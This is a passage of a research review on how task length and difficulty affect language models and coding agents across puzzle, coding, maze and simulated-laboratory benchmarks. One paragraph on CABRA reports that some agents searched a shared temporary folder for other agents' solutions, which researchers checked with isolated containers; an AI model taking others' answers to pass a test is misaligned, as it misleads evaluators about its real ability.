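The stages may have added a difficulty, however. A model that starts partway through the solution has to work out which part of the recursive method comes next, whereas a model writing one continuous answer can keep track of its plan. When two copies of Gemini took turns, the results were worse, and the trouble started at 4 disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

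Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. With a boat that holds four, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. A simple routine works, in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. It never separates an actor from their own agent, and it takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini had the most trouble with only five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work, so the difficulty came from finding a valid sequence rather than from the length of the task.

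In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of the disks (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*). They turned Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 into agents that made one move per tool call. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. If poor tracking had been the main problem, the agents should have handled more disks than the same models did when writing out the whole solution at once. Instead, their performance collapsed at fewer disks, and the failures were associated with looping through earlier positions.

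The agents in this test did not receive the solution method. An agent that followed the method correctly would never loop, so these failures suggest that the agents either had no method or did not follow it. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once and tested the agents without the long chains of reasoning that reasoning models produce, so it is uncertain exactly where performance collapses.

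### Supplying a method the models could follow

Raju and Netrapalli always used 10 disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first c moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. The prompt gave a rule for choosing the disk: write the move number in binary, find the rightmost 1, and move the disk for that position. Accuracy still fell as c increased in all three models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1).

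Raju and Netrapalli found that the simple formula p^n fitted their data on such repetitive tasks poorly. They propose that small errors in how a model weighs earlier text build up over a long task, and that it writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the model can go wrong. When q = 2, it simplifies to

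accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 79% at 50 and 40% at 200. The threshold formula therefore predicts nearly perfect scores on short tasks followed by a steeper fall. It fitted most of their tasks well, but that does not prove that errors arise this way.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and allowed no tools. In one condition, the model saw only the strategy and the current position each time it made a move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got any given move wrong in at most 8% of attempts. Errors at that rate would ruin a solution with thousands of moves, but voting among several attempts at each move can remove most of these errors.

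Voting was less effective on Checker Jumping. Most moves were easy, but at 12 or more checkers per side o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and asking it again usually produced the same mistake. When it also planned several moves ahead, it could solve puzzles with 13 checkers per side, which take 195 moves. So even when a model has the right strategy, the number of moves doesn't fully determine how hard execution is.

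### What the disk count measured

Adding disks mainly tested how far a model could carry out a known method without tools. Supplying the method made little difference in Apple's study, and accuracy fell as the task got longer even when Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks fixed and gave the model a rule for each move. The looping agents are a partial exception because their failures may have begun with the choice of method.

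Lawsen's program test measured whether a model could produce the method in a usable form. A program for 15 disks is no longer than a program for 3, so the number of disks probably wouldn't have affected scores if Apple's team had accepted programs. A correct program doesn't show that the model could write out all 32,767 moves itself. It also doesn't show that the model discovered the method, because it may have recalled a standard solution from its training data.

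The two tests' results are therefore compatible. Much of the dispute is about whether careful execution by hand is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues think it is, and compare tool use to a student using software in an exam on integration. Forbidding tools is reasonable in a study of what a language model can do unaided, but a benchmark of agents that normally have a command line would need a separate reason to forbid programs.

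### Newer models on the same puzzles

The 2025 collapse points do not apply to newer models. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of Apple's paper, cautioned that larger models had already overcome many of the limits identified in earlier papers. By December 2025, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reported that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of a set of increasingly long Tower of Hanoi puzzles without any special planning system.

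*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it had the best overall results, with about 80% of its attempts correct, and solved harder levels of Checker Jumping than any other model. Success on one long puzzle was therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

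Utsho and colleagues did not raise the token limit for harder levels, and they counted incomplete answers as collapses, so some failures on the longest puzzles could still come from running out of tokens. Their models also had to work without tools, which can matter far more than the choice of model. On a different task, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports 1% accuracy without tools and 88% with code execution.

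## Coding tasks scaled up when agents can write programs

The models in Apple's study had to write out every move of a long solution. In October 2026, Balepur and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland published CABRA, a benchmark in which language models attempt the same programming tasks with and without tools, at sizes from 5 to 200. They wanted to know which kinds of size still make a task harder once an agent can search files and run code.

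### How CABRA builds its tasks

CABRA generates each program from a call graph, a diagram with arrows from each function to the functions it calls. The functions perform random operations on numbers, strings or arrays. The programs have no real purpose, but the designers fully control their structure.

The agent must make one of five standard edits. In one, a function has a new multiplier parameter, which the agent must pass down through the call graph to every function below. The functions at the bottom must apply the multiplier to their results. The other four edits are to delete functions that the program never uses, pass an extra return value up through the callers, move repeated calls to a slow function into a shared caller, and move a duplicated calculation into a shared function lower down.

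Four difficulty settings change the size of these tasks, one at a time.

| Setting | What increases from 5 to 200 | What an agent can do with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to edit | Functions that the edit affects | Write a script that makes the same change everywhere |
| Functions to ignore | Unrelated functions in the same program | Search the text for the relevant names |
| Runtime steps | Loop steps that decide which branch of the code runs | Run the code and look at the result |
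| Instructions | Extra requirements, such as a comment or check to insert | Write code for each requirement, then insert it with a script |

Each setting has six values: 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The deletion task can't be combined with extra instructions, which leaves 19 pairs of setting and edit. With three types of data, six values and 20 programs for each combination, there are 19 × 3 × 6 × 20 = 6,840 tasks.

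The grader runs every function in the edited program on 50 random inputs and compares the outputs with those of a correct version. It also checks requirements that don't affect the outputs, such as deleting the unused functions. A single failed check fails the whole task, as a single misnamed file does in the renaming example.

### Scores with and without tools

Eight language models worked without tools and returned the whole edited program in one answer. Six agents worked in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, which let them read and edit files and run shell commands.

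Without tools, accuracy fell in all four settings as tasks grew. The agents stayed nearly perfect on most tasks up to size 200, except in the setting where the number of instructions grew. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were tested both with and without tools. In the other three settings, both models declined without tools but held steady as agents, and at the largest size GPT-5.4 Mini with tools beat GPT-5.5 without them.

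The agents' logs show that they often handled the growing number of functions to edit by writing scripts with Python's syntax-tree library, which represents a program as a structure that code can search and change. For functions to ignore, they used grep, a standard text-search command. For runtime steps, they ran the function. An agent can run 200 steps of a loop as easily as 5, while a model without tools has to trace each step without running it.

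However, the comparison changes more than the tools. Models without tools had to reproduce every function they were supposed to leave alone, so adding functions to ignore also gave them more text to copy. Balepur and colleagues tried asking for a list of changes instead, but most models did worse in that format. They also repeated runs until they got a program the grader could read, so the scores leave out some formatting failures.

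Some agents also looked for other agents' solutions on the shared machine. About 11% of runs used a shared temporary folder, mostly for harmless reasons. The results changed little when Balepur and colleagues removed those runs and when they repeated a subset of tasks with each agent in its own isolated container.

### What a flat line near 100% shows

In the model success = D × E(n), the chance of discovery, D, and the chance of correct execution, E(n), are both at most 1. If an agent scores 98% at every size, both must therefore be at least 0.98 at every size. So a flat line near the top shows that the agent nearly always had a method and carried it out reliably over the range tested.

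The flat line doesn't show whether the method was difficult to find. In CABRA, it probably wasn't, because each prompt described the required edit and included a worked example. The agent still had to decide whether to write a script, but any experienced programmer would think of that. A benchmark with a hidden rule that took great insight to work out could produce the same flat line, provided the agents always worked it out.

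You can't tell the method from the line alone either, because an agent that edited 200 functions one at a time could still score 95% if it got 99.97% of them right. Based on the logs, agents seem to have mixed scripts with individual edits. When the number of functions to edit grew, 38% of tool calls were shell commands, which include scripts, and 23% were calls to the basic editing tool.

The distinction matters beyond the tested range. Suppose an agent edits each function by hand with 99.99% accuracy and its errors are independent. It would score 99.95% at 5 functions and 98% at 200, a decline that would look flat on most graphs. At 5,000 functions, it would score only 61%. An agent with a correct script would show no such decline as long as the larger programs contained nothing new. Balepur and colleagues note that finding the agents' limits in these settings could require enormous tasks,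 and they looked for a different kind of difficulty instead.

### Why instructions still mattered

At 200 instructions, every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 became less accurate. Each instruction requires a small addition to every affected function, such as a comment, a printed message or a check that a value isn't 30. A script can repeat the addition across functions, but the agent first has to translate each instruction into code. That translation work grows with the number of instructions, so it counts as execution.

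A longer list of requirements doesn't always have this effect. Balepur and colleagues also asked agents to rename n variables in one long calculation. Models without tools got worse as n grew, but the agents did not. Every line of the renaming list gives an old name and a new one in the same format, so a short script can apply the whole list. CABRA's extra instructions vary in wording. One asks for a check that a value "differs from 30", while another asks the agent to "make sure" that a value does not equal −30. This difference in regularity may explain the results, but Balepur and colleagues did not test this directly, which they could do by giving agents the same 200 instructions in a uniform table.

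### Effort can grow while the score stays flat

Balepur and colleagues sorted the agents' tool calls by purpose, including reading code, analysing it, searching, editing and testing. As the number of functions to edit or to ignore grew, agents spent more tokens on reading and analysis, though their accuracy barely changed. They spent more tokens on editing only when the number of instructions grew. No type of work grew much with the number of runtime steps, as one would expect when agents can get the answer by running the function.

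Size can therefore affect an agent even when its score stays flat. Under a tight token limit, the extra token use might have caused some failures. Across all the study's tasks, GPT-5.5 cost $3,042 as an agent with tools and $1,440 without them.

Balepur and colleagues examined published logs of six models on SWE-bench Verified to see whether reading and analysis also matter in real software. They compared several measures of an agent's work with whether it solved the problem. The number of reading and analysis calls had the strongest correlation with success, at −0.200. Lines edited, a common measure of a coding task's size, had a correlation of −0.159. These correlations account for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success, so neither measure predicts failure well.

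The direction of cause is also unclear. Hard problems may require more reading, but an agent that has already gone wrong may also read more while trying to recover. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for differences between the six models, the best predictor was the agent's total token use, and struggling agents could easily use more tokens on every activity. These logs were a reason to test reading and analysis in a controlled task, but they can't establish that the real problems were hard because they required understanding code.

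### Merging two classes

The controlled task starts with two classes that perform almost the same calculation. The agent must move everything they share into a parent class and leave only the real differences in the original classes. CABRA disguises the shared code by renaming variables, reordering lines, splitting or combining steps, swapping terms and replacing expressions such as 3a with a + a + a.

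The difficulty setting is the number of lines in each class, again from 5 to 200. The number of lines to move grows in proportion to this setting, but the number of possible matches grows with its square, from 25 pairs of lines for two 5-line classes to 40,000 for two 200-line classes.

This time the agents' accuracy fell as the task grew, and they made many more analysis calls. The merged code still gave the right outputs in more than 90% of cases. Most failures came from agents missing some of the shared logic and leaving too many lines in the original classes. Accuracy also fell when there were three or five real differences instead of one. Removing the renamed variables raised accuracy more than removing any other disguise.

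Accuracy was much higher when Balepur and colleagues told the agents that the classes differed by exactly one line. They conclude that the hard part is searching for the smallest possible set of differences. The hint may also have helped agents check their work. An agent that has left six lines in each class can't easily determine whether six is the minimum unless it has been told that the answer is one.

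Balepur and colleagues describe this as a kind of size that is hard to handle with a script. That may be true of the scripts these agents wrote, but it's less clear that no good script exists. An agent could run both classes on the same random inputs and compare the values at each step, ignoring variable names. The first value without a match would point to a difference, which the agent could correct for before continuing. Such a program would still have to handle steps that CABRA had split or combined, but it might work about as well on 200 lines as on 20. If agents used it, the number of lines might lose most of its effect, and the task would mainly test whether an agent thinks of this approach. A falling score shows that the agents lacked a method that scales or couldn't carry it out, but it doesn't show that no such method exists.

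### Forbidding generated code

In CABRA, agents could write scripts in a familiar language with familiar tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents in languages where even simple programs are awkward to write. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands and no named variables, so adding two numbers means moving a pointer along a row of memory cells and changing them one unit at a time. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can move through it in any of four directions.

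Six agents attempted 80 short problems in each of four such languages. A beginner might solve these problems in Python; examples include sorting a list and finding a greatest common divisor. Agents could test their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers. An answer counted only if it passed all six hidden tests. The prompt included a summary of the language but no advice on strategy.

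The strongest agents often used metaprogramming: instead of writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 by hand, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten 1,884-character program failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed. The generator tracked memory cells by name, and Opus could reuse its parts on later problems.

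Sharma and colleagues then required the two strongest agents to write the unfamiliar languages directly. Both did much worse on Brainfuck and Befunge-98. In another comparison on Brainfuck, the researchers allowed generators, but only in one familiar language at a time.

| Agent | Generator in Python | Generator in JavaScript | Generator in Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
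| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

*Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.*

The agents did nearly as well with generators in other languages as with Python ones, apart from a moderate drop for Opus in Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 15 more problems than Opus with Python generators, but only 2 more when generators were banned, so most of its advantage on this language came from what it could do with a generator.

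To enforce the ban, Sharma and colleagues took away the shell and every other tool that could run a generator. An agent without a shell also can't write a script to test its program on many inputs, so some of the drop may come from weaker testing. A cleaner experiment would let agents keep their test scripts and block only scripts that generate code.

This study gives better evidence of strategy discovery than CABRA does, because nothing in the prompt suggested a generator and the weaker agents mostly failed. "Discovery" may still be too strong a word, since programs that produce other programs are common and the agents had surely seen many in their training data. The successful agents had to recognise without help that a familiar technique suited an unfamiliar problem, and then build a generator that worked. Sharma and colleagues ran separate experiments with advice and helper code to find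 out which of these abilities the weaker agents lacked.

Sharma and colleagues also varied the limit on how many times an agent could test each problem locally, from 3 runs to no limit. More test runs helped Opus on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Befunge-98 but not on Brainfuck. They made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved almost nothing at any limit. An agent gains little from feedback on a failed program if it has no workable way to fix it.

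### Do restricted tools explain AgentCE-Bench?

In AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling benchmark described earlier, adding empty cells or decoys lowered scores. None of the 13 models tested kept a perfect score on the larger, harder grids, and the best averaged 84.9% overall. This may be because Yang and colleagues gave the agents no way to write a program.

The list of tools supports at least part of this explanation. None of the agent's 11 tools runs code. The agent can fill or clear a cell, look up items, ask which candidates for a cell meet a condition such as a price below 460, and check whether a cell or the whole grid obeys the rules. The checks return only yes or no, and the agent has a limited number of candidate queries and whole-grid checks.

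The same search would be easy for a program with full access to the data. Yang and colleagues describe a grid with five empty cells and 15 decoys, with 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys in four of the cells and none in the fifth. After the program removes the candidates that break a cell's own rule, each cell has only its correct item and its decoys left, so there are 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 288 combinations to check. Even the largest setting, with 21 empty cells and 25 decoys, has at most about 10.6 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

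The restricted tools prevent scripting, but scripting wouldn't necessarily keep scores flat as the number of cells grows. Yang and colleagues never ran the benchmark with a code tool. A code tool alone might not be enough, because the program would still need the candidates' prices and other attributes, which the agent can only get through the limited queries. To separate these effects, a designer could run the same models with the current tools, then with a code tool added, and then with a code tool and the data files. If the number of cells stopped affecting scores only in the last version, limited information would be the main obstacle.

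Yang and colleagues also tested open-weight models, some of them very small, while most of CABRA's agents used leading commercial ones. Each combination of cells and decoys appears in only six grids, one for each subject area, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. Agents had to finish within 600 steps. MiniMax M2.1 averaged 454, so it may have run out of steps on some of the larger grids, and in those cases its score would partly reflect the limit.

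When Yang and colleagues made 10% or 30% of tool calls fail at random, one model's scores fell, especially on grids with more empty cells and decoys. A larger grid needs more calls, so the agent faces more failures. This result fits the view that these agents depend on long sequences of separate calls.

The tool restrictions can still be reasonable, since some business systems offer only a fixed set of queries. But the scores measure only how well agents perform with those tools.

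### Changing only the tools

The best way to learn how much a difficulty setting depends on tools is to vary both while keeping the model the same. *BeyondBench* (2025) does this by running nine models on easy, medium and hard problem sets under five conditions: no tools, a calculator, code execution, web search, and all three tools. A designer can then see whether code execution in particular affects scores, and at which difficulty level.

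Other comparisons change more than one variable at once. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the 100 research-level mathematics questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) without a code interpreter and 90 with one. But the run with the interpreter also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain can't be attributed to the interpreter alone. Without the interpreter, the model gave no answer to 16 questions, often after using up its tokens on repeated web searches.

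Tools may matter more as tasks get longer. *ToolMATH* (2026) gives models mathematics problems with the intended tools, only unsuitable tools, or no tools. On its hard set, having the intended tools made an especially large difference for problems that needed more steps. The hard set consists of problems for which an automatic process had failed to produce a working solution with tools, so it may exaggerate how much the right tools help in general.

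Agents don't always use code tools well. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how much damage models did to documents over a long series of edits. Code could have helped them change only the relevant parts, but the four models tested did about 6% more damage with tools than without. They tended to rewrite whole files even when they could have run a program. *IMProofBench* (2025) found the opposite habit in GPT-5. Its score on research-level mathematics dropped by as much as 10% when it had a code interpreter, and the suggested reason is that it treated mathematical questions as programming tasks. In both cases, a benchmark designer could have been wrong to assume that access to code would remove the effect of task size.

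Some difficulty settings still affect scores even when agents use code successfully. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about the results of simulated trading strategies. All four models with tools answered every easy question correctly, but only 50% to 70% of the hard ones. There were only ten questions at each level, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The easy questions require a single value, such as a closing price on a given date, while the hard ones require measures that take several steps to calculate, such as the largest fall from a peak. A script that looks up one price will work just as well on a thousand dates, but the agent has to write a different program to calculate the largest fall.

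## Mazes and simulated laboratories with several settings varied separately

CABRA's prompts described each edit, so its agents had little to discover. Two environments from November 2026 hide more from the agent and let their designers vary task length separately from what the agent has to work out. Their results seem to conflict. In a maze, the newest agents could follow long routes but never worked out how to use a switch. In a set of simulated laboratories, a strong model handled more complicated hidden systems well but often failed when an investigation had many stages.

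### A maze with unexplained switches

The maze environment is MultiNet v2.0, from *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*. The agent must reach a goal tile on a grid of 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 cells. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare that it is done. The prompt lists these actions and the goal but doesn't explain what any object does.

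To open a door, the agent picks up a key of the same colour by standing on it, then toggles the door from a neighbouring cell. To open a gate, the agent stands on a switch, which looks like a circle on the floor, and toggles it. The gate may be some distance away, and nothing in the picture connects it to the switch. The designers can add or remove each mechanism without changing the graphics, the actions or the scoring. They can also add decoys, such as a switch that does nothing, or put a switch behind a locked door so that the agent has to open the door first.

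A solver finds the shortest solution to every maze by breadth-first search. It looks at every situation the agent could reach in one action, then in two, and so on until one of them is the goal. A situation includes the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying, and which doors and gates are open, so the solver can also count how many actions remain from any point in an attempt. The progress score uses this count:

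progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end) / (actions needed at the start)

Suppose the shortest solution takes 60 actions. An agent that fetches the key, opens the door and stops when it still needs at least 36 actions to reach the goal has a progress score of 0.4. An agent that stops beside the goal but on the wrong side of a closed gate gets no credit for being close, because the solver counts the trip back to the switch.

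Five models attempted each of 50 mazes once. Fifteen mazes had no switch, and the other 35 had at least one switch and gate.

| Model | Solved, no switch (of 15) | Solved, with a switch (of 35) | Mean progress | Variation in progress explained by path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 10.9% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 17.9% |
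| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.9% |

*Path length is the number of actions in the shortest solution.*

The last column gives R², the share of the variation in progress that a straight-line fit explains. Path length explained a modest share for the three earlier models and almost none for the two newer ones.

### How path length lost its importance on short mazes

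MultiNet's designers first compared settings using the combined results of the three earlier models. Over all 50 mazes, path length explained the most variation in progress (17.1%), followed by the number of gates (12.2%), switches (10.4%) and decoys (3.0%). When they kept only the mazes with solutions of 45 actions or fewer, gates explained 25.5% of the variation, switches 24.7% and path length only 1.2%.

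R² could fall even if path length were just as harmful in the short mazes, because a setting explains less variation when it varies less. The short mazes cover only about a third of the full range of path lengths. If each extra action reduced progress by the same amount in both sets of mazes, and everything else varied as much as before, path length would account for about a ninth as much variation, since variance depends on the square of the spread. R² would then fall from 17.1% to about 2%, close to the 1.2% that the designers found.

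The averages fit this explanation. Mean progress was 0.287 on mazes of up to 30 actions, 0.240 on those of 31 to 45, 0.141 on those of 46 to 60, and 0.070 on longer ones. The drop between the two shortest groups is small and could be due to chance, but progress fell there at roughly the same rate per action as over the whole range.

Gates probably gained importance because of a floor effect. The earlier models made so little progress on long mazes that a gate could hardly reduce it further, while on short mazes a gate could reduce it more. The ranking of the settings therefore depended on how much the designers varied each one.

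A narrow range can't explain the low figures for Astra and Opus 5.5, because they attempted the same 50 mazes as the others. But those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because progress is measured as a fraction of the route and neither model got past the switch problem on 35 mazes. An agent that always stops at the first gate gets credit for the part of the route before it, and that fraction can stay the same when the route is longer.

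The mazes without switches give a better test of execution. Astra solved three 14 × 14 mazes that take 77 to 85 actions, and Opus 5.5 solved four that take 77 to 89. The earlier models failed all 60 of their attempts on grids of that size. So the newer models can carry out long routes when they know how everything on the route works.

### Is discovery the limit?

MultiNet's designers conclude that the main remaining limit is discovering what unfamiliar objects do. The agents' action records support this. In 38 of their 105 attempts at switch mazes, the earlier models successfully navigated to a working switch and stood on it. A single toggle would then have opened the gate, but they flipped only two switches in total.

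The newer models seem to have misunderstood what a switch is. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and toggled gates 66 times as if they were doors, but it never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus 5.5 did much the same. Opus 5.5 hit a wall on only 2% of its forward moves and Astra on 7%, compared with 51% to 82% for the earlier models, so misperceiving the maze is not an obvious explanation. Both models also aimed actions at the switches, so they had noticed that something was there.

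Opus 5.5 also had trouble with keys, which it had to stand on to pick up. It tried to pick up a key from a neighbouring cell 570 times and while standing on one only 7 times. All eight of its failures on mazes without switches ended with attempts from a neighbouring cell. That is how keys are picked up in MiniGrid, a popular maze library on which MultiNet is based. An agent can evidently know what a key is for without discovering where to stand to pick it up.

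This is more evidence for the discovery explanation, but it also complicates the comparison between keys and switches. The agent toggles a door from the next cell and a switch from on top of it, so the mechanisms differ in more than how familiar their purpose is. The designers note that their conclusion rests on one unfamiliar mechanism, and that the way they drew the switch could be responsible for the result.

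If the models were limited by discovery, telling them how switches work should have helped. The designers tried something like this before the main test, when they compared 12 ways of presenting the task. The models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when given the mechanisms' positions but no explanation, and in 25 when given an explanation of how each mechanism works.

That result can't settle the matter, because the comparison used 15 other mazes, only the three earlier models, and a written description of the current state alongside the images. The paper doesn't report how many of the 15 mazes had a switch. If six or fewer did, all 27 solves could have come from mazes without one, and explaining switches might have added little. If more than six did, the models must have solved some switch mazes without an explanation, and their failure in the main test would have more to do with how they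 saw the maze than with being generally unable to discover what a switch does.

The written description had a much larger effect than the explanation. When the designers removed the description, solves fell from 27 to 5. They still left it out of the main test to see whether a model could work out what an action had done by comparing one picture with the next. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual environments for training agents, gives similar evidence that images alone can hold a model back. Adding captions improved training in all four environments tested. On a task about finding the longest path, the model with images alone made little progress, while the one with captions came close to the best possible score.

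The missing experiment is to tell Astra and Opus 5.5 about the switch and rerun the 35 mazes with images only, much as researchers have disclosed the rules in other games. If the models then solved most of the mazes, discovery would be the limit under those conditions, whereas continued failure would mean that something else was limiting them.

### Memory can look like a failure to discover

The harness may also have made discovery harder than necessary. MultiNet sends every turn as a separate message with the current image and the three previous ones. The text lists the mechanisms that the agent has operated, but a failed attempt drops out of the record after three steps, so the agent can't build a list of things that don't work. When Opus 5.5 repeated a useless action a few times, its next prompt could be identical to the last, which gave it no new reason to try something else. This happened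 with 472 of its 2,599 prompts.

The rule for ending stalled attempts may also have cut some experiments short. The paper describes a stall as 30 steps with no change in position, inventory or mechanisms. Yet all 39 of Astra's failures ended in a stall, even though it moved among a median of seven cells in its last 30 steps, all of which it had visited before. The rule in use must therefore have been stricter than the description, and it may have counted moves to previously visited cells as no change. Such a rule could end an attempt while the agent was going back to test a switch.

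Astra can discover unexplained rules in other settings, such as ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% when the harness also kept its hidden reasoning between calls and compressed long conversations. At a lower reasoning setting, the same change raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9%. The scoring rewards both finishing levels and using few actions. ARC Prize also observed that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they usually play about as efficiently as people do, which suggests that most of the difficulty in these games is in discovering the mechanics.

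OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

This shows that a low score in a game with hidden rules can come from losing the results of earlier experiments. It doesn't show that Astra would learn to use the switch if it had a better memory, because the games and the mazes differ in many ways. MultiNet best supports the narrow conclusion that none of the five models reliably found out how to operate this switch with pictures alone and a three-step memory, rather than a general limit on discovery.

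### What scripted policies show

MultiNet's solver shows that a maze is solvable and how many actions it takes. It doesn't show how hard the rules are to work out, because the effect of a switch is built into it. Scripted policies with less built-in knowledge or less planning can show more about what a task requires.

*Factoriax* (2026), a simulator based on the factory-building game Factorio, comes with a script that always follows the same plan. It puts miners on every patch of ore, then builds the machines for each part of a rocket, returning to the miners for material between phases. The script completed the rocket on all 16 maps its designers tried. As in the file task, a new map therefore doesn't require a new strategy.

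A script that succeeds without understanding the task is more worrying for a benchmark meant to test understanding. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that doesn't work out what a game is about. It divides each image into blocks of colour, maps every screen it reaches, and moves to the nearest screen with an untried action. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3.

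With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the systematic explorer completed 19 levels. After about as many actions, a random policy completed 6 of the levels in the three private games, and an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 5. Some early levels could evidently be solved by chance or by trying many actions, so finishing one was poor evidence that an agent had found the rule. The systematic explorer did much worse on later levels with very large numbers of possible screens. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as well as completed levels, which also reduces the benefit of this kind of search.

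Designers can also keep the rest of the agent the same and change only how it explores. *OPINE-World* (2026) compared versions of one agent on ARC-AGI-3 with 400 actions per game. The choice of experiments mattered at this budget. The full system, which chooses its experiments deliberately, completed 141 of 183 levels, compared with 115 for a version without that part and 106 for one that sometimes explored a random object instead.

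### Laboratories that have to defeat shortcuts

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) uses scripted policies to decide which tasks to include. It has 27 families of simulated investigations, including puzzles, electrical circuits, chemistry and program repair. The agent runs experiments on a hidden system within a budget, then commits to an answer that a program checks. Every prompt states the complete scoring rule.

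In the easiest version of one family, group testing, one of 32 samples is contaminated and the agent may run five tests. Each test shows whether a chosen group contains the contaminated sample. To succeed every time, the agent must halve the possibilities with each test, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Before admitting a difficulty level, Lorup runs three kinds of script on 64 practice instances:

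- The solver sees only what an agent would see. It keeps track of every explanation that fits the evidence and chooses the experiment that best separates them. It must succeed at least 75% of the time.
- The naive policy is the best plausible approach that avoids real deduction, such as testing things in a fixed order. It may succeed at most 25% of the time.
- Shortcut policies follow habits that could pass for skill, such as measuring only at the two ends of the allowed range. None may succeed more than 35% of the time.

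The rule excludes levels that cannot be solved with the available evidence and levels that a known trick would solve. Lorup acknowledges that the rule does not guard against tricks nobody has thought to script.

Another policy runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order and then passes the results to the solver for analysis. It is the most useful of these scripts for separating kinds of discovery, although Lorup doesn't use it to admit or reject levels. If the policy succeeds, the standard experiments provide enough evidence, and any remaining difficulty lies in interpreting the results. If it fails, the agent has to choose its experiments well.

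The fixed-order policy's success rate varied widely between families. In one, the agent must decide which of four mechanisms produced some measurements and then predict a new value. The policy solved 98% to 100% of these tasks, depending on the level, so the choice of experiments hardly mattered. In another, the agent must find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by asking whether particular sets obey it. The policy solved only 2% to 28% of these, because it asked questions in a fixed order and the budget was too small to ask about every set. In a third, the agent must locate an object inside a heated plate, and the policy solved 47% to 58%.

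The fixed-order policy can fail even when the agent doesn't need to react to each result. In a family of tasks about biological networks, the policy solved only 5% to 17%. The agent had to choose its experiments well, but Lorup found that it could work out a complete plan from the map of the network before running any of them, without changing the plan as results came in.

The file-renaming task could use the same check. A script could open a fixed selection of files and pass them to a program that infers naming rules perfectly. If the program nearly always found the rule, an agent that failed would have drawn the wrong conclusion from evidence that was easy to get. If the program often failed, knowing which files to open would be part of the task.

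### How much of the difficulty was a token limit?

The harder part of Openhagen Worlds extends 15 of the families in two ways. One adds structure to a single question, such as more possible explanations or an extra step of inference. The other is a campaign in which the agent must commit to three, five, or at least eight successive answers about the same hidden system. Later answers can depend on earlier ones, all stages share one experiment budget, and a single wrong answer fails the campaign.

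Lorup ran two models on 84 instances, one for each combination of family and level. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played them twice, first at its default reasoning setting with at most 16,384 tokens per call, then at its maximum setting with up to 393,216.

| Task | V4.1 Flash, 16,384 tokens | V4.1 Flash, maximum | GPT-6.1 Sol | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added structure, level 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
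| Added structure, level 2 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Added structure, level 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Campaign, 3 stages | 6 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Campaign, 5 stages | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
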